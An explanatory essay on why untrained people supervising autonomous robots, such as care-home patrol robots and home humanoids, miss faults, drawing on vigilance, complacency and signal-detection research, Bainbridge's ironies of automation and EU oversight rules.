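# Why people without technical training struggle to detect faults in the autonomous robots they supervise

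## What an untrained robot supervisor is asked to do

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts in them for stretches of time without a person steering it. Such robots carry supplies through hospitals, move goods around warehouses and, more recently, do chores in private homes. Partly automated cars, which steer and brake for their drivers, belong to the same category. Most of these machines rely on a person, called the operator, to watch them and intervene when something goes wrong. An intervention can be stopping, correcting, redirecting or taking over from the robot. The operator may stand beside the robot or follow it on a screen in another city.

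Many operators have no training in robotics or engineering. These non-specialist operators, or novices, may be nurses or warehouse pickers who know the work better than any roboticist but have little idea of how the robot works. This lack of knowledge causes some of their difficulty in detecting faults. Other difficulties affect experts too, because people generally check a dependable machine too seldom (automation complacency) and get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). The robot can also go wrong without any outward sign. The distinction between these causes matters because a training course does little to help an operator detect a fault that the robot doesn't show.

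### From looking at the robot to acting in time

Suppose a care worker on the night shift in a residential home looks after a dozen residents and supervises a wheeled robot. The robot patrols the corridors, points a camera through each open door and sends a message if its software detects somebody on the floor. The care worker has a tablet with a map, the camera picture and a stop button. One night the robot's estimate of its position is off by one door. It logs room 8 as room 9 and turns back before reaching the last room, where a resident has fallen, but the tablet shows "patrol complete".

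To catch this, the care worker has to get through six steps:

1. Look at the robot or the tablet during the round.
2. Notice something unusual, here the early turn.
3. Recognise it as a fault and not, say, a new route.
4. Work out the cause: the position is off by one door, so the rest of the log is wrong too.
5. Choose an intervention, which might be sending the robot back, restarting it or walking to the last room.
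6. Do it while it can still help the resident.

If the operator fails at any step, the resident stays on the floor. A care worker who never glances at the tablet gets the same outcome as one who sees the early turn, finds it odd but cannot locate the right menu, so a count of missed failures does not show which step went wrong. The chances of success at each step also multiply. If an operator manages each step nine times in ten (an invented figure), given success at the steps before it, the chance of completing all six is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. If the operator looks at the right moment only one time in five, improving the later steps cannot raise the overall chance above one in five.

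*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures and adapts an older model of how people process warnings into a more detailed version of this chain. In the adapted model, a source, usually the robot, sends a signal through a channel, which may be a light, a sound, a screen or the way the robot moves. The person must notice the signal and keep paying attention to it, understand it using what they already know, and judge it in light of their existing beliefs and attitudes. They must then be motivated to respond, decide what to do and do it. A bottleneck at one stage impedes the stages after it, and later stages also affect earlier ones. For example, a care worker who has come to believe that the patrols are reliable has less reason to look at the next one.

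The source and the channel are part of the robot, so communication can fail before the operator makes any mistake. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that some problems, such as missing data, produce no obvious symptoms. Other changes in a robot's behaviour are visible, but people who are inexperienced, poorly informed about the situation or not watching still miss them. Only someone looking at the robot will see a warning light on its body, and a low-battery beep can go unheard in a noisy room.

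To recognise a fault, a supervisor has to compare the robot's behaviour with a mental model, an internal picture of how the robot works that is used to predict what it will do. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research on computer users who built such models to fit their own experience, even where they had no evidence for them. They also describe an experiment in which a humanoid robot was made to cheat at rock–paper–scissors in two ways. Participants often took it for a malfunction when the robot announced a different gesture from the one it had made, but for deliberate cheating when it changed the gesture itself. A novice on a night shift has to make the same kind of judgement, with less information, when a robot turns early in a corridor.

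The link between a fault's symptoms and its cause is often unclear even to trained roboticists, according to research that Honig and Oron-Gilad cite. The operator can sometimes act without knowing the cause. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes an imagined forklift driver whose automatic emergency brake fails to react when a colleague steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes by hand in time, without knowing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was to blame. Putting things right, however, often does require a diagnosis. A care worker who only halts the patrol robot still has a log in which several rooms carry the wrong number, and has no reason to distrust it.

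People take longer to choose what to do when they have more options, and novices tend to take the first option that seems good enough. Motivation is another stage, easy to overlook and not covered by the six steps. Somebody who cannot repair a robot must at least want to report it, and they may not if the failure affects them little, particularly where the interface is hard to use.

Honig and Oron-Gilad assembled the model from existing literature, much of it about warnings and computers, and did not test it experimentally. The robot studies they drew on provided little evidence about situations like the care worker's. All but one dealt with errors that arose while the person was interacting with the robot, and the exception was a proposal without a formal evaluation. Sixteen of the 52 used participants with little experience of robots, 30 did not state participants' experience, and only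 four included both experienced and inexperienced people. As of 2018, there was therefore very little direct evidence on how much of the difficulty comes from being untrained.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists who study detection classify outcomes by whether a fault was present and whether the person reacted. Reacting to a real fault is a hit, and failing to react to one is a miss. Reacting when there is no fault is a false alarm. The fourth outcome, leaving a working robot alone, is what happens on most shifts.

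An operator's performance depends on false alarms as well as on faults caught. A care worker who stopped every patrol would never miss a fault but would be useless as a supervisor. For the same operator, the rarer faults are, the larger the share of stops that are needless. In an invented example, ten of 1,010 patrols have a fault, and an operator catches eight of the ten and needlessly stops 5% of the sound patrols. That makes eight faults caught and 50 false alarms, so only about one stop in seven finds a fault. This operator is rather good by ordinary standards, yet most interventions will seem to them a waste of time. The natural response is to intervene less, which means missing some of those eight faults.

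The robot's behaviour can also cause false alarms. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite findings that people sometimes interpret intentional but unexpected behaviour as an error, and they therefore define failure broadly, to include perceived failures as well as actual ones. This definition suits a study of what users think of a robot, but not a study of detection. If a robot that is working properly counts as having failed because it looks odd, the operator who stops it is credited with a correct detection, and false alarms are no longer counted. Judging a supervisor requires keeping what the robot did separate from what the supervisor thought it did.

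### What can go wrong, and what shows

A fault is a defect or a wrong internal state, and a failure occurs when the robot doesn't do what it should as a result. Honig and Oron-Gilad add an error between the two. In their example, poor lighting (the fault) leads to a face-recognition error, which leads to the failure. An onlooker sees at most the failure.

One classification separates technical failures, which arise in hardware or software, from interaction failures, which arise when the robot deals with people or its surroundings. It is simpler for a supervisor to follow the order in which the robot works, starting with its body and continuing through sensing, deciding and moving.

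| Kind of failure | Example on the night patrol | What the care worker could see |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A wheel comes off | The robot tilts and stops |
| Perception | The software classes a person on a dim floor as a blanket | The robot drives past at normal speed |
| Planning | The route leaves out a corridor | Normal driving, in the wrong places |
| Execution | The robot stops short of a door, so the camera covers half the room | A small error of position, visible from close by |

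The slipped position estimate is a perception failure, and so is the imagined forklift's brake if its sensors or software did not register the colleague. Both are silent failures, which the robot does not report and an onlooker can see little or no sign of. Hardware faults are usually easy for a novice to detect, since anyone can see that a wheel has come off. Perception and planning failures are harder to detect because the robot may move faultlessly, and the only clue is a mismatch between what it does and what the situation requires. Knowing the job can help a supervisor who does not know the machine. For example, a care worker who remembers that the last room belongs to someone unsteady on their feet may check it whatever the tablet shows.

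Psychologists draw a similar line between deciding and doing when they classify human error. A mistake is a wrong action that the person meant to take, a slip is a right intention carried out badly, and a lapse is a failure of memory or attention. Honig and Oron-Gilad use these terms only for people, not for a robot's planning and execution failures. The care worker can commit all three. Sending the robot back down the corridor on the basis of a wrong map would be a mistake, tapping "resume" instead of "stop" would be a slip, and pausing the patrol to let a bed through and then forgetting to restart it would be a lapse. An intervention can therefore add a new failure to the one it was meant to fix. None of the 52 studies in the review focused on human error.

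### Who supervises robots in 2026

Home humanoids are the newest case, and they show how unclear the supervisor's role can be. In late October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a household robot about the height of an adult. Coacci (2025), in *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation*, gave the price as $20,000 and the expected delivery as 2026. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a factory in California is now building the robots, and customers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest.

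On its product page, 1X promises early owners of its NEO robot basic autonomy. For complex tasks that NEO does not know, a company "Expert" can supervise it remotely at scheduled times. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO can open a door by itself, but a task of more than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. The Expert's supervision amounts to remote control. According to SMARTmania, the Expert looks through two cameras in the robot's head and steers its movements with a virtual-reality headset, after the owner has booked the session and let the Expert in. Owners with a headset can steer the robot themselves. In an early press trial, a person controlled every movement, and NEO still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

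An Expert who is moving NEO's hands has every reason to pay attention. When NEO does scheduled chores with no Expert connected, the householder has a task like the care worker's. The householder, who bought the robot to avoid doing the chores, is then the person in a position to notice a failure, and can monitor the robot through an app.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, sells cleaning visits by humanoid robots rather than the robots themselves. Its invite-only service began in late July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The robots vacuum, wipe counters and clear light clutter, but do no tasks involving ladders, medication or cash. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, chief executive Alex Koch says that a human operator and AI jointly control each robot. Tau requires an adult to stay at home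 for the whole visit. Two people are therefore in a position to catch a failure: the operator, who has the controls and a camera view, and the adult, who is in the home but presumably knows nothing about the robot.

Hospital staff who share corridors with delivery robots must attend to patients at the same time, much like the care worker. Unlike most robot supervisors, drivers of partly automated cars hold a licence for the task itself, but they may have only seconds to complete all six steps.

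### What EU law requires of the overseer

Two European Union laws describe this role, but as of December 2026 neither set of duties applies yet. The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Its text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official law database, defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must give that person "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to safety, and only while able to see its working area directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The second law, the AI Act, covers human oversight in Article 14. Under the current wording,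 given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law also on EUR-Lex, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from Article 14's direct scope and instead requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

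The explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* presents that last change as a relocation of the protection. Social Europe objects that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations in the meantime, and that technical standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. Social Europe is right that there is a gap, but the move need not lengthen it, because Article 14 will not bind other regulated products before August 2028 either. Whether the gap grows depends largely on whether the Commission keeps to its date.

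The AI Act has also been criticized for what it requires when it does apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A care worker with twelve residents and one tablet may know that people over-rely on machines and still have no time to check. The alert in the Machinery Regulation would not reveal every fault either. The regulation defines the supervisory function as remote surveillance that is not permanent, which allows for the supervisor to look away, and it requires the machine to perform its safety functions, such as detecting obstacles, by itself. Those functions may keep the patrol robot from running anyone over, but if the robot misses a room and its software still registers a complete patrol, the software has no reason to send an alert.

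## Theory: why watching a reliable machine is hard

Researchers first studied how people monitor automatic systems in plant operators, pilots and radar observers, nearly all of whom were highly trained. The resulting theory therefore mainly explains difficulties that novices share with experts.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that when automatic controllers replace manual control in industrial plants, automation meant to remove problems with the human operator may enlarge them. Bainbridge calls this an irony because the result is the opposite of what people expect.

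A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or fetch someone more experienced. The operator has to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than an ordinary day does.

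Automation has also taken away operators' practice at manual control. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and undershoot the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people learn how it behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge adds that manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller doesn't have that time.

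Bainbridge thinks that monitoring a machine is no easier than doing the work by hand. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. Nobody can verify a computer's decisions in real time when it works faster and weighs more variables than a person can, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

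A good controller can also hide a failure by correcting for its effects until they are too large to correct. If a patrol robot has a worn wheel, the steering software might compensate so well that the robot drives straight until the wheel gives way. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Bainbridge also suggested that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most operator training. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea to remedies such as training and procedures, which can also increase the problem they are meant to solve.

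*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper based on existing studies and examples, mostly from plants that are expensive or dangerous to stop. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown. Her concern about manual takeover therefore matters less for the patrol robot, which can usually stand still in a corridor without hurting anyone, than for a partly automated car on a motorway. Her concern about monitoring applies to both, because even with a stop button, the supervisor has to know when to press it.

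Bainbridge also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained from manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have. Householders with a new humanoid robot are an extreme case of that later generation, because they have never controlled such a machine. Care workers, however, do have knowledge of their residents, and it could fade if a robot does all the rounds.

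### The vigilance decrement

Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring draw on research that began in the Second World War. British observers on aircraft over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

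Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory using the Clock Test, in which participants watched a moving clock hand and reported rare irregularities in its movement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews and similar teams, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

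Mackworth found that detection fell by about 10%, so watchers still caught most of what they caught at the start. Bainbridge overstates this result by citing it for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and by calling monitoring for unlikely events "humanly impossible". The fall is still a good reason not to make a human watcher the only safeguard against a rare and dangerous event.

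How well people detect signals also depends on the signals themselves. In the experiments that the chapter reviews, people detected more signals when these were strong, frequent and regular. Longer signals were also easier to detect, up to about four seconds. People detected sounds better than visual signals, and did worse when a signal could appear anywhere. Robot failures are mostly rare, irregular and visual, and can occur anywhere in the scene. The effect of complexity is less clear. In one experiment, watching three displays at once made the decrement much steeper. In others, people watched between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decrement, though they missed signals throughout. These results are not enough to predict how quickly a householder's attention will fade while a humanoid tidies the kitchen.

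A fall in hits can also have more than one cause. The invented operator described earlier caught eight of ten faulty patrols and needlessly stopped 5% of 1,000 sound ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgements, assumes that every patrol gives the operator some impression of strangeness. In its simplest form, the impressions from sound patrols follow a bell curve, and those from faulty patrols follow the same curve moved up the scale. The operator intervenes when the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

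d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this operator, d′ is about 2.5. Suppose that after weeks of mostly needless stops, the operator starts waiting for stronger evidence and stops only 1% of the sound patrols. If d′ stays the same, the hit rate falls from 80% to 56%. The operator can still tell faulty patrols from sound ones as well as before, but now misses more than four faults in ten. In return, the operator makes about 16 stops instead of 58, and more than a third of them are for real faults.

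According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decrement often reflects this kind of shift in the criterion, perhaps because people learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events. Researchers have analysed the decrement in these terms since the early 1960s (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*), but *Beyond detection rate* criticises current methods for still relying largely on single measures such as the detection rate. The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters in practice because a clearer display could help an operator who can no longer tell good patrols from bad, while one who has become reluctant to intervene may need a reason to act on weaker evidence.

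More than 75 years of research have not settled why performance declines, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*. One family of theories, described in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, treats watching as hard work that uses up limited mental resources. In a recent experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, periodically telling participants how well they were doing reduced the decline. These theories don't easily explain that result, because it is unclear why feedback would restore used-up resources. Few robot supervisors get such feedback, and a care worker who misses a faulty patrol may never find out.

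### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

An operator can look at the right moment and still not grasp what is happening. Human factors researchers say such an operator lacks situation awareness. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, list its three levels as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and thinking ahead. On the night patrol, an operator might see the robot turn early (perception) without realising that its position is off by one door (comprehension) or foreseeing that it will skip the last room (projection). A failure of perception undermines the other two levels.

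Operators are out of the loop when they have lost one or more of these levels while automation did the work. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, gives three reasons why this happens:

- They watch less closely because their vigilance fades or because they trust the system.
- Automation changes the information that reaches them, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. For example, a care worker who walks the corridor hears a resident call out, while one who reads a tablet may not.
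- They process information passively. Someone who chooses the route has to think about where to go next, and someone who watches the robot choose it does not.

Operators who are out of the loop take longer to detect a problem, and then longer to work out what the system is doing and take over. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they passively watched recorded traffic. The controllers were professionals looking at a familiar kind of display, so lack of training can't explain the result.

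Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) generalizes this as the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust it is, the less aware its operators will be and the less able to take over when needed. Figures from self-driving car tests in Endsley's slides suggest why. In 2017, Waymo's test cars drove about 5,600 miles for each disengagement, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. At that rate, someone who drives 11,000 miles a year would have to take over about twice a year. American drivers averaged about 490,000 miles per crash, so although many disengagements would not have ended in a crash, the cars still seemed to need a watchful person.

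The conundrum concerns how well people take over, so it doesn't imply that better automation makes a system more dangerous. In an invented example, a robot fails on ten of every 1,000 patrols and its operator catches eight, so two failures get through. If an upgrade cuts the failures to one and the operator's detection rate falls to 20%, an average of 0.8 get through and the residents are safer. If it cuts the failures only to five and the detection rate falls to 40%, three get through and the residents are worse off. The outcome depends on how fast detection falls as reliability rises, and that rate can't be inferred from the conundrum.

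### Complacency as a matter of attention

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation complacency occurs when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. This differs from the everyday sense of complacency as smugness or laziness. A 1993 flight-simulation experiment, for instance, found the effect only when participants had other tasks besides monitoring. On this account, the care worker stops checking the tablet because a resident needs help getting to the toilet and the robot seems to be managing on its own.

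Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias in a similar way, treating it and complacency as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central part. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong output. Accepting "patrol complete" and going back to other work would be an error of omission. If the robot with the slipped position did detect a fall in room 8, it would report room 9. A care worker who heard a cry from room 8 but still ran to room 9 would be making an error of commission.

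According to the review, complacency and bias occur in both naive and expert participants, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent bias. Telling people to be careful is therefore a weak remedy, which is a problem for a law that relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias. The review covers studies of automation and decision aids up to 2010, and other kinds of training might work better.

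If the attentional account is right, different supervisors have different problems. The care worker has too much else to do. A remote operator with one screen and no other duties should be less prone to complacency, but the long, uneventful watch produces a vigilance decrement. That operator may also daydream. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more under higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. They suggest that complacency may free mental capacity for unrelated thoughts, but also that mind wandering might come first and encourage complacency.

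Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object to the word "complacency". In a passage from 2000 that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they write that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when the misses "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They also argue that checking a reliable system only rarely can be the best use of an operator's time. An operator who does this will miss some faults, so misses alone can't prove complacency. Investigators would need to show that the operator checked less often than they should have, and accident reports that blame complacency may not do so.

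### How often an operator should look

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an operator looks at a robot at random moments, on average once every T seconds, and a fault becomes irreversible w seconds after it begins. The chance that no look falls within those w seconds is e^(−w/T), so the chance of catching the fault is

P = 1 − e^(−w/T)

If the fault becomes irreversible after 10 seconds, an operator who looks at random times, every 30 seconds on average, has a chance of 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%, of looking in time. Looking every 10 seconds on average raises this to about 63%. Reaching 90% would require looking about every 4.3 seconds on average, which leaves little time for anything else.

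The formula assumes that the average rate of looking is constant, that each look is independent of the others, and that nothing about the fault, such as a loud bang, attracts the operator's eye. It also assumes that a single look is enough to recognise the fault and that the intervention takes no time. Changing these assumptions can matter a great deal:

| Assumption | Look every 30 seconds | Look every 10 seconds |
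|---|---|---|
| Random looks, as above | 28% | 63% |
| Looks at exactly regular intervals | 33% | 100% |
| Random looks, and the intervention takes 4 seconds | 18% | 45% |
| Random looks, each with a 50% chance of revealing the fault | 15% | 39% |

Slow failures leave supervisors more time to notice them. If staff can still help a fallen resident within an hour, a care worker who checks the tablet every 30 minutes on average has an 86% chance of looking in time. The obstacle is then the display, which shows "patrol complete" even though the resident has fallen.

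The same formula supports Moray and Inagaki. Let each look cost k, for instance in time taken from residents, let faults arise at a rate f, and let each missed fault cost L. Looking at an average rate r = 1/T then has a total cost, per unit of time, of

k·r + f·L·e^(−w·r)

This is lowest when the share of faults missed, e^(−w·r), equals k/(f·L·w). If k/(f·L·w) is 1 or more, the operator does best not to look at all. Because f is in the denominator, halving the fault rate doubles the share of faults that an ideal operator misses. Suppose an operator does best to look at a robot every 10 seconds and catches 63% of its faults that way. If the robot becomes half as likely to fail, the operator does best to look about every 33 seconds and catches 26%. There are half as many faults and the operator misses twice the share of them, so the number missed stays the same. Someone who compared only the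 two percentages would conclude that the operator had become complacent.

An ideal operator in this model knows how often the robot fails and how much harm a missed failure does, but real operators can only guess. The harm may also fall on someone other than the operator. A care worker saves time by not looking, but the resident is the one left lying on the floor when a failure is missed. A rate of looking that suits the worker may therefore be far too low for the resident.

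*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to set such a standard for a real monitoring task by defining the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the formula above, the best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, so whether reliability justifies looking less depends on how a model treats costs. The model gave mixed results when applied to data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability used their attention less efficiently overall, which could suggest complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

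Moray and Inagaki's objection is compatible with much of Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which explains where an operator's attention goes, whether or not shifting it to other tasks is wise. But the objection implies that we can't infer from a missed failure that the operator has a character flaw, or even that they made a mistake.

### What follows for novices

Bainbridge notes that knowing how a complex process should behave takes special training or special displays. Without an accurate mental model, a novice lacks the expectations needed to recognize a fault. The care worker sees nothing unusual when the patrol robot turns early, but a roboticist may find the turn suspicious, knowing that the robot estimates its position and that the estimate can be wrong.

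If this is right, untrained supervisors should be at a small disadvantage with obvious hardware faults and silent failures, and at the largest disadvantage with failures that are visible but need interpreting. They should also raise more false alarms when a working robot does something unusual. In signal detection terms, they have lower sensitivity, so urging them to intervene sooner would mostly replace misses with false alarms. Looking more often would help them less than the table suggests, because the 50% row assumes that each look is an independent chance to detect the fault. Someone who doesn't know that an early turn matters can watch the whole turn without detecting anything wrong.

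Novices may also misjudge how often to check the robot. When they don't recognise a failure, they count it as a success, so the robot seems more reliable than it is. A novice who notices half the faults may check the robot as rarely as an ideal operator would check one that fails half as often.

Practice might reduce some of these disadvantages. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic. After that, their performance did not decline over time. Novices, who have to think about each thing they see, should therefore tire sooner than people who have learned to recognise particular faults. But this kind of practice requires faults that look alike each time, and robot failures often don't.

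Researchers can test many of these predictions by varying a robot's reliability, giving some participants a second task, and showing the same faults to trained and untrained people. A second task should lower detection in both groups. The gap between the groups should appear mainly in failures that need interpreting, and it should narrow when a display shows what the robot is meant to be doing. Counting false alarms as well as hits would help researchers distinguish sensitivity to faults from reluctance to intervene. To answer Moray and Inagaki, researchers would also need to record where participants look and fix the relative value of monitoring and other work, for instance by paying participants for faults caught and for other work completed.

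Rare faults are much harder to reproduce in the laboratory. An hour-long session has to include enough faults to measure detection, which makes the robot far less reliable than one that fails twice a year, and people detect frequent signals better than rare ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people trained with frequent signals continue to detect more when signals become rare, so a practice session full of faults may make participants perform better in the study than they would at home. Bainbridge's claims about fading skills, and about later generations who never had them, would take months or years to test.

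## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

Much of the theory of complacency rests on experiments in which people watched gauges on a desktop computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 participants and four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. An automated system monitored the engine gauges and fixed most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. They also had two manual tasks in one experiment, but only had to watch the gauges in the other.

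### The flight task

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe a 24-person version of the experiment with manual tasks. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred in one window, and pumped fuel between tanks in another to hold two of them at a set level. A third window showed four gauges whose pointers normally hovered around the centre.

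One of the pointers shifted away from the centre sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, indicating a malfunction. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the software fixed it in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the gauge reset itself. The care worker's tablet is similarly falsely reassuring when it shows "patrol complete" after the robot has skipped a room.

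For one group, the automation's reliability never changed. The automation caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of these people and nine of every 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, so average reliability was the same in both groups.

Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference between the two groups was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every ten-minute block after that. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or varied. The gauges were therefore easy to monitor until participants had other tasks to do at the same time. This finding is the main experimental support for treating complacency as a matter of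 attention.

Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes did not do significantly better than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that the automation's consistency would matter, based on a psychological theory called premature cognitive commitment, which holds that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first use it and that every similar encounter reinforces that idea. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

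The group that caught far more failures was not significantly worse than the constant group at tracking or managing fuel. The constant group could apparently have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse on the other tasks, although a small difference could easily go undetected with only 24 participants. This weakens the defence, based on Moray and Inagaki's argument, that the constant group had other work to do and may have been right to look at the gauges only rarely. It is still hard to say how much monitoring was enough, because the researchers told participants to supervise the automation but also to focus on the other two tasks.

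According to the formula for random looks, a person with ten seconds to react would catch 33% of failures by looking at the gauges every 25 seconds on average, and 82% by looking about every six seconds. Both figures assume that people always notice a shifted pointer when they look, so the participants may have looked more often than this.

If the 33% detection rate for malfunctions the automation missed holds for everyone in the constant group, the 87.5% automation and its operator together caught about 92% of all malfunctions. The alternating automation was less reliable on average, but together with its more watchful operator it caught about 95%. This is a poor reason to make robots less reliable, because the gain depends on the operator catching many more failures, shift after shift. It does show why a care home can't judge how safe its residents will be from a test of the robot alone.

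### When the automation seldom fails

One fair objection is that these failure rates are unrealistic, since an engine monitor that misses one malfunction in eight would be unacceptable in a real aircraft. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) addressed this objection with an experiment in which the automation failed only once. About half of the participants who had other tasks to do missed the failure, so the high number of failures can't be the only reason people overlooked them in 1993. The result doesn't show that rarity made detection worse, because a detection rate of about 50% is no lower than the 33% in the earlier experiment.

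Automation had almost no effect in an older experiment in which it rarely failed. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, asked 40 university students to watch a simulated radar screen that always showed 16 aircraft. For two hours, the students looked for pairs flying at the same altitude on the same path. Half of them had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs, and the other half had no aid. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

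Students with the aid found 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed (20 students with two pairs each), although the researchers had expected them to stop searching. The unaided students found 36 of 40. Every miss in both groups came at the second failure. The aid's one visible drawback was a delay the first time it failed, when students who had it took 28.2 seconds on average to find the pair, compared with 14.1 seconds for the others. By the end of the session, the difference had shrunk to about two seconds and was no longer significant.

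The time limits may explain much of the contrast with the flight task. In the radar task, a pair of aircraft stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, while a shifted pointer in the flight task stayed for only ten. A person who looks at random times, every 25 seconds on average, has a 33% chance of looking within ten seconds but a 97% chance of looking within 90. Detection rates could therefore differ widely between two experiments even if people monitored equally laxly in both. A slow robot failure, such as a patrol that ends one room early, resembles the radar task, while a humanoid tipping a pan off a stove is closer to the flight task.

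The instructions differed too. Thackray and Touchstone told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of their task, which they suggest kept the students motivated. The students also had no unrelated task comparable to managing fuel, though they had to watch for lost altitude readings.

With so few people, however, the null result is weak evidence. At the second failure, 15 of the 20 aided students and 16 of the 20 unaided ones found the pair. A rough 95% confidence interval for the aid's effect on detection runs from 31 percentage points worse to 21 points better. An effect as large as the one in the flight task looks unlikely, but the aid could still have made detection considerably worse.

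### Looking, noticing and trusting

Eye-tracking can help show whether an operator who missed a failure was looking at the time. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite an experiment in which operators who missed automation failures looked less at the automated part of the screen. They also cite two attempts to solve the problem by moving that part to the centre of the screen, neither of which worked. Apparently, people can have the display in front of them and still be attending to something else. Putting a robot's status at the top of a care worker's tablet therefore does not guarantee that the care worker will read it.

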